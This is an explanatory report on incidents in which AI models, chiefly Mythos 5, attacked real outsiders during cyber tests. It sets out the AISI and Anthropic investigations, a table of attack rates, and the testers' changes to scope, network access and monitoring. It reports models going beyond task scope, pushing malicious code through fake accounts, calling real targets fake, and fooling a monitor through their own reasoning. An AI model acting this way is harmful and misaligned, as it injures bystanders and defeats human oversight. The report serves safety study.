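AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the case on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They added statements to the summary that the model had been using in place of its older record, saying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

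After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Even after 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Anthropic had found that one blunt statement stopped Mythos 5 from using its planned route. This may be consistent with AISI's result, because Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, while AISI put its additions in a long summary of past work. Anthropic's reminders also lost much of their effect within a few turns.

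Most of the other models that AISI tested this way also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. This finding depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. The table compares the results with those of Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag tasks.

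| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: did something severely harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |

Mythos 5 did worst by a wide margin in both experiments, but the results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 look very different. AISI counted only the last stage of an attack, while Anthropic also counted earlier steps, such as faking an identity, and set tasks that had no permitted solution. A developer that ran only one of these tests could conclude that it had nearly solved the problem or that a third of runs still went badly wrong, depending on which test it ran.

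The models' reasoning also differed when they did not attack. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore weak evidence of restraint, and a more capable model with the same tendencies might attack more often.

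Anthropic's own October study supported the same conclusion. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of reruns from one point in the record, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that the two organisations disagree about why newer Claude models do better. The cause may be better training, or the newer models may recognise the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's simulated runs, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often.

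Anthropic has some direct evidence for the effect of training. It took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it with more of the tasks that teach a model to stay within limits. This version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. But the scores come from simulated scenarios, and the retrained version may have scored lower partly because it had become better at recognising them.

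### Configuration or model behaviour

None of the four incidents at Irregular would have happened if its machines had been offline. AISI likewise concedes that its own choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. The models could reach real systems because the test machines were connected to the internet. At Irregular, the setup also gave the models a reason to mistake those systems for part of the exercise, because Claude had been told that there was no internet and hacking exercises often contain realistic details.

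The configuration doesn't explain why models behaved so differently in the same situation. When Anthropic restarted several models at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to take the next step every time, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of reruns. A false statement about the internet can't explain AISI's case either, because those agents knew they had access.

Anthropic's September account is therefore more convincing than its July one. Isolating the test would have prevented the harm at Irregular, but a model that reasons its way past a limit in a test may do the same in a product. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes Anthropic's view that the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these".

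Anthropic is judging its own model and tests, and AISI is judging its own test design. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents at Irregular, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period in question. METR will also review AISI's case.

In these incidents, Mythos 5 wrote that real targets were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating attacks in simulated tests as important evidence, even when the model says that it is in a simulation.

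### What an impossible task does to a test

Several of these runs unintentionally left the model with no permitted way to succeed. The research model's target had shut down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it going. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions made it look as if the only solution lay outside the intended scope.

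Such an error lowers the score because the model fails a task it might have been able to do. It also makes a persistent model more likely to look outside the task's scope. In a hypothetical test, ten of the 100 tasks are broken. A model solves 80% of the sound tasks, and it goes out of scope in 1% of runs on sound tasks and 30% of runs on broken ones.

| | 90 sound tasks | 10 broken tasks | Whole test |
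|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 72 | 0 | 72% instead of 80% |
| Expected runs out of scope | 0.9 | 3 | 3.9, about three-quarters of them on broken tasks |

If the model finds the flag by going out of scope, the error can instead raise the score.

Broken tasks only partly explain why agents went out of scope. AISI found that some did so even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

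One remedy is to let the model give up. Anthropic reran the research model's task with a command for ending it without penalty if the environment had failed. When the model got this command soon after its target had gone down, it always used it within four turns. When it got the command after it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of reruns. But this option can also lower a capability score, because a model may wrongly decide that a hard task is impossible. Testers can limit this by checking each claim of failure and restarting the run if the task was sound.

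### Realism and containment

A capability test should give the model what a real attacker would have, including internet access. Testers who cut the connection may underestimate the model, which adds to the elicitation gap *g*. But with a live connection, a mistake by the model can affect people who never agreed to take part. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

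Giving agents more access does not always make a test realistic in a useful way. AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, but they could also use it to open accounts and write to strangers. Hosting tools inside the test network would have met much of the stated need. Testers can estimate what a test loses without a connection by running the same tasks online and offline, under close supervision, on a model they already know well. If the scores hardly differ, the connection is not worth the risk.

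A drawback of making simulations more realistic is that a convincing website becomes weaker evidence to a model that it has reached the real internet. Anthropic suspects that training has a similar effect, because many of its training tasks use simulated websites and its models may therefore assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

### What the testers changed, and what it costs in accuracy

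Anthropic and AISI paused some of their tests and changed how they run them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets rules for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic follows them too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made its promised changes by 1 October and could resume most of its testing. OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, monitoring and incident handling.

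| Change | Adopted by | How it can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| State what is in and out of scope | Anthropic | May rule out a real attacker's route, or make the target easier to find |
| Restrict the network | Anthropic, AISI | The model may lack a tool or a piece of information |
| Check that tasks can be solved | Anthropic, AISI | May leave out tasks too hard for anyone to check |
| Monitor runs live and stop violations | Anthropic, AISI | False alarms end runs that would have succeeded |

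Anthropic wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. If a claim is wrong, the model may use it to explain away evidence to the contrary, whereas an instruction still applies when someone has misconfigured the machine. Stating limits usually takes little away from a capability test, since no tester wants to measure attacks on bystanders. It is more of a problem in a propensity test, because it can change the behavior being measured. In one of AISI's simulated exercises, a more explicit ban on internet access almost eliminated Astra's out-of-scope attacks. A developer can learn little from that lower rate about what happens when a customer forgets to state the limits, so a simulated test without them is still useful.

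Under Anthropic's rules, hacking tests have no internet access by default, and testers must confirm this before each evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer controls, which it was already using in its other tests. Restricting internet access probably reduces accuracy more than the other changes do, because testers can't foresee every tool or document an agent might want. They should report a score from a closed network as a lower bound on what an attacker with internet access could achieve.

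Anthropic also asks testers to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox before the real test, without internet access and under close supervision. By the rule of three, 300 independent attempts without an escape would still be consistent with 50 escapes in 5,000 test runs.

Checking that a task has a solution mostly makes the score more accurate, because it removes failures that have nothing to do with the model. The surest check is for someone to solve the task, but a test made only of such tasks can't show that a model has gone beyond what its testers can do. Testers could keep unsolved tasks in a separate, more tightly sealed set and leave failures on them out of the main score.

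Anthropic's new monitor blocks an action before it takes effect, ends the run and alerts a person. Such a monitor has to account for the scope of the exercise. The filters in Anthropic's released products would have flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each of the three July incidents, including many that the task permitted.

Even rare false alarms matter in a long run. The run in which Mythos 5 published its package contained about 1,880 actions. If a monitor wrongly stopped one harmless action in 1,000, the chance of an unnecessary stop during a run of that length would be

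1 − 0.999¹⁸⁸⁰ ≈ 85%

Testers can avoid some of the damage by not counting a stopped run as a failure. If 60 of 100 runs succeed, 30 fail and the monitor stops 10, the score lies between 60% and 70%, and a cautious developer would use 70%. Testers can also have a person review each alarm and restart the runs that were harmless.

A monitor can also miss a real violation. A monitor that Anthropic used to review finished work flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. To catch this kind of failure, a monitor should also assess the actions without the model's explanation.

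Before July, Anthropic relied mainly on the configuration of a contractor's machines for protection. Its new rules add several other protections, but they also give the company more say over how outsiders test its models. A developer could use a strict rule on scope or internet access to keep an unwelcome result from appearing. The safety checks also take up some of the limited time outside testers get. Developers could reduce both problems by agreeing on common rules with independent testers and by not counting the checks as testing time. OpenAI has said it will bring together national institutes, independent testers and other developers to work on shared practices, and Irregular is writing a paper on how to contain such tests.
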